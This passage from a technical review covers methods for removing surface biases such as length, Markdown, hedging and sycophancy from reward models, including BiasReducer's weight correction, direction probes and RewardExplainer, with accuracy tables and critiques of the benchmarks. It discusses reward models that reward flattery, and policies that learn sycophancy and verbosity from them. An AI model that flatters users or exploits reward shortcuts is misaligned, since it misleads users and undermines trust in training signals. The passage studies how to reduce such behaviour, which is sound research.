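A reward model's last step multiplies the hidden state h by a list of weights w to get the score, and BiasReducer changes only these weights. It first trains an encoder that turns hidden states into a set of numbers, one of them assigned to each attribute. The number for length, for example, has to follow differences in word count and has to rise when a response is rewritten to be longer. BiasReducer then finds the direction C in which the hidden state tends to move as the number for an attribute rises, and reduces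 the weights along that direction:

new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

The product w·C measures how much the score rises along C. It becomes zero at λ = 1 and changes sign when λ is above 1. For each attribute, BiasReducer uses the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than two percentage points.

For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each correction would change the scores. This ranking needs no preference labels. One version applies only the top-ranked correction, and another combines up to four. The table gives average accuracy over five reward models. Fine-tuning means further training on extra preference pairs built to weaken surface biases.

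| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuning | One correction | Up to four corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.7% (+6.2) | 60.8% (+8.3) |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% (+15.7) | 50.8% (+18.0) |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% (+6.0) | 73.9% (+6.9) |

Most of the gain comes from the first correction. The others add 2.1, 2.3 and 0.9 points, which is between an eighth and a quarter of the total. Allowing six corrections instead of two changes the average gain by less than one point on every benchmark, and sometimes reduces it.

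One reason may be that the attributes overlap, so the first correction already removes part of the others. For one reward model, BiasReducer ranked sycophancy first on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, although those pairs are built to differ in length and Markdown. The encoder's numbers also have an average correlation of only 0.55 with the attributes they represent. The "sycophancy" correction may therefore remove much general style.

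Overlap can also make one correction undo another. Suppose a hidden state has three parts, the third of which is content, and the reward model's weights are (1, 1, 1). Length has the direction (1, 0, 0) and formatting has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Correcting length gives (0, 1, 1). Correcting formatting afterwards gives (−0.48, 0.36, 1), so the reward model now penalises length. BiasReducer also applies its corrections one after another, and its limit on lost accuracy restricts the damage but doesn't prevent the reversal.

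The benchmarks can't reveal such a reversal. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response and the longer one had at least as much Markdown. A reward model that always picked the shorter response would score 100%. Similarly, in the Hard pairs of RM-Bench, the worse response always has the more elaborate style. Without results on pairs where the better response has the more elaborate style, we can't rule out that part of the gains comes from a new bias towards plain, short answers.

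Benchmark scores alone can't show how a policy will change, so the training experiment is more informative. Liu and colleagues trained two small policies with one of the reward models, before and after correcting it, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers. For Qwen3-4B, quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10, and the average answer shrank from 331 to 285 words. For Llama 3.2 3B, quality barely changed (4.02 to 4.01), and the average answer shrank from 318 to 291 words. Ratings for unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy fell for both policies. Claude did not rate overconfidence.

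### Biases that a single direction cannot remove

*One Bias After Another* tests which biases a simple correction can remove from five reward models. It uses the probe described earlier for length, and finds each direction by subtracting the average hidden state of responses that lack a feature from the average for responses that have it. To correct several biases at once, it first makes the directions perpendicular to each other. In the three-part example above, this would leave (0, 0, 1), with no reversal.

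The probe worked for length, expressions of uncertainty and position (a preference that depends on the order of the answers). In the uncertainty test, some answers began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Ideally, a reward model would rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong and direct wrong ones. All five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, and hedging a correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average.

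After the correction, the models preferred the direct version when they ranked the plain answers correctly and the hedged version when they ranked them wrongly. The probe had removed a general bias against hedging without making the models favour hedging in every case.

The probe did not successfully correct sycophancy or the tendency to reward or penalise responses for resembling a particular language model's writing style. The paper suggests that such features are entangled with quality and with each other, so removing a single direction tends to redirect the bias.

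BiasReducer's results on sycophancy seem to contradict this, because BiasReducer also removes one direction per attribute. But the studies may measure different things. BiasReducer identifies sycophancy from signals in the text and from rewrites, while DIR's version of sycophancy was always the same four words. Removing a preference for flattering phrases is probably easier than stopping a reward model from favouring answers that agree with a user's mistake.

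### What each added attribute requires

The format-only model is the only separate biased model in the table below. The other methods change what the reward model represents or how it turns that representation into a score.

| Method | Separate biased model? | What it changes | What each attribute requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format-only model | Yes | Training of the main reward model | A count |
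| DIR | No, a predictor of the attribute | Training of the main reward model | A bias label for every pair |
| CIRM | No | Selected neurons during scoring | A count |
| Probe | No | The last hidden state during scoring | Responses with and without the feature |
| BiasReducer | No | The final weights | A text measure and usually rewrites |

Direct edits take much less compute because they don't require retraining, and developers can apply them to a reward model they did not train. The advantage of a biased model is that it learns from the labels how strongly each feature predicts preference, and in which direction. Product-of-experts training can use that information without a separate setting for each feature, whereas DIR and BiasReducer require developers to choose the strength of each correction or a rule for setting it.

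Every method in the table requires a way to measure or demonstrate the attribute, and the measurements tend to be less reliable for attributes that a script can't count.

Some attributes also carry information about quality. A numbered list makes instructions easier to follow, and a confident tone is appropriate when the answer is right. BiasReducer's results suggest that ignoring this information lowers accuracy. For one reward model, setting λ to 1 for every attribute raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs by 22.8 points, but the method's chosen settings raised it by only 9.2 because they had to stay within the two-point limit on lost accuracy. Removing the whole dependence would evidently have lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by more than that limit. Correcting more attributes increases such losses, although the list of attributes may not need to be complete, since content only has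 to outweigh all the remaining shortcuts combined.

### Looking for biases that nobody listed

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to remove the need for a list of named biases. They train a language model, the explainer, to read two responses and describe in plain words what might have earned one of them the higher score, such as "opens by restating the question" (an invented example).

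He and colleagues check each description by experiment. A language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The description passes only if the first change raises the reward model's score and the second lowers it. They then train the explainer to prefer descriptions that pass. Because the test measures changes in the score, it can detect a shortcut even when the ranking stays the same. Alavi found that this matters when a model relies on many shortcuts at once.

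For FsfairX, 48.4% of the best explainer's descriptions passed both parts of the test. The pass rate was 32.3% before the training on test results, 35.6% for GPT-4o and 21.1% for an earlier method that uses a fixed list of attributes. Across three reward models and three explainers, the trained explainers' pass rates ranged from 38.0% to 48.4%. More than half of the descriptions fail, so a developer needs to test each one before acting on it.

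The method is also less open-ended than it sounds. Its training data include two collections of known reward-model weaknesses, which may steer the explainer towards familiar biases. The explainer can only describe behaviours that differ between the two responses it reads. Passing the test shows that a behaviour raises the score, but not whether it should. He and colleagues keep only behaviours that appear unrelated to quality, a judgment that preference labels can't settle.

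Once a bias has a name, a developer can write a measure for it and add that measure to a bias-only model. He et al. instead add the behaviour to rejected responses and train the reward model further on the new pairs. An experiment by Zhang et al. shows the risk of this approach. If a behaviour appears only in rejected responses, it predicts rejection perfectly, and a few hundred such pairs might be enough to create the opposite bias. Adding the behaviour to an equal number of chosen responses would avoid that.
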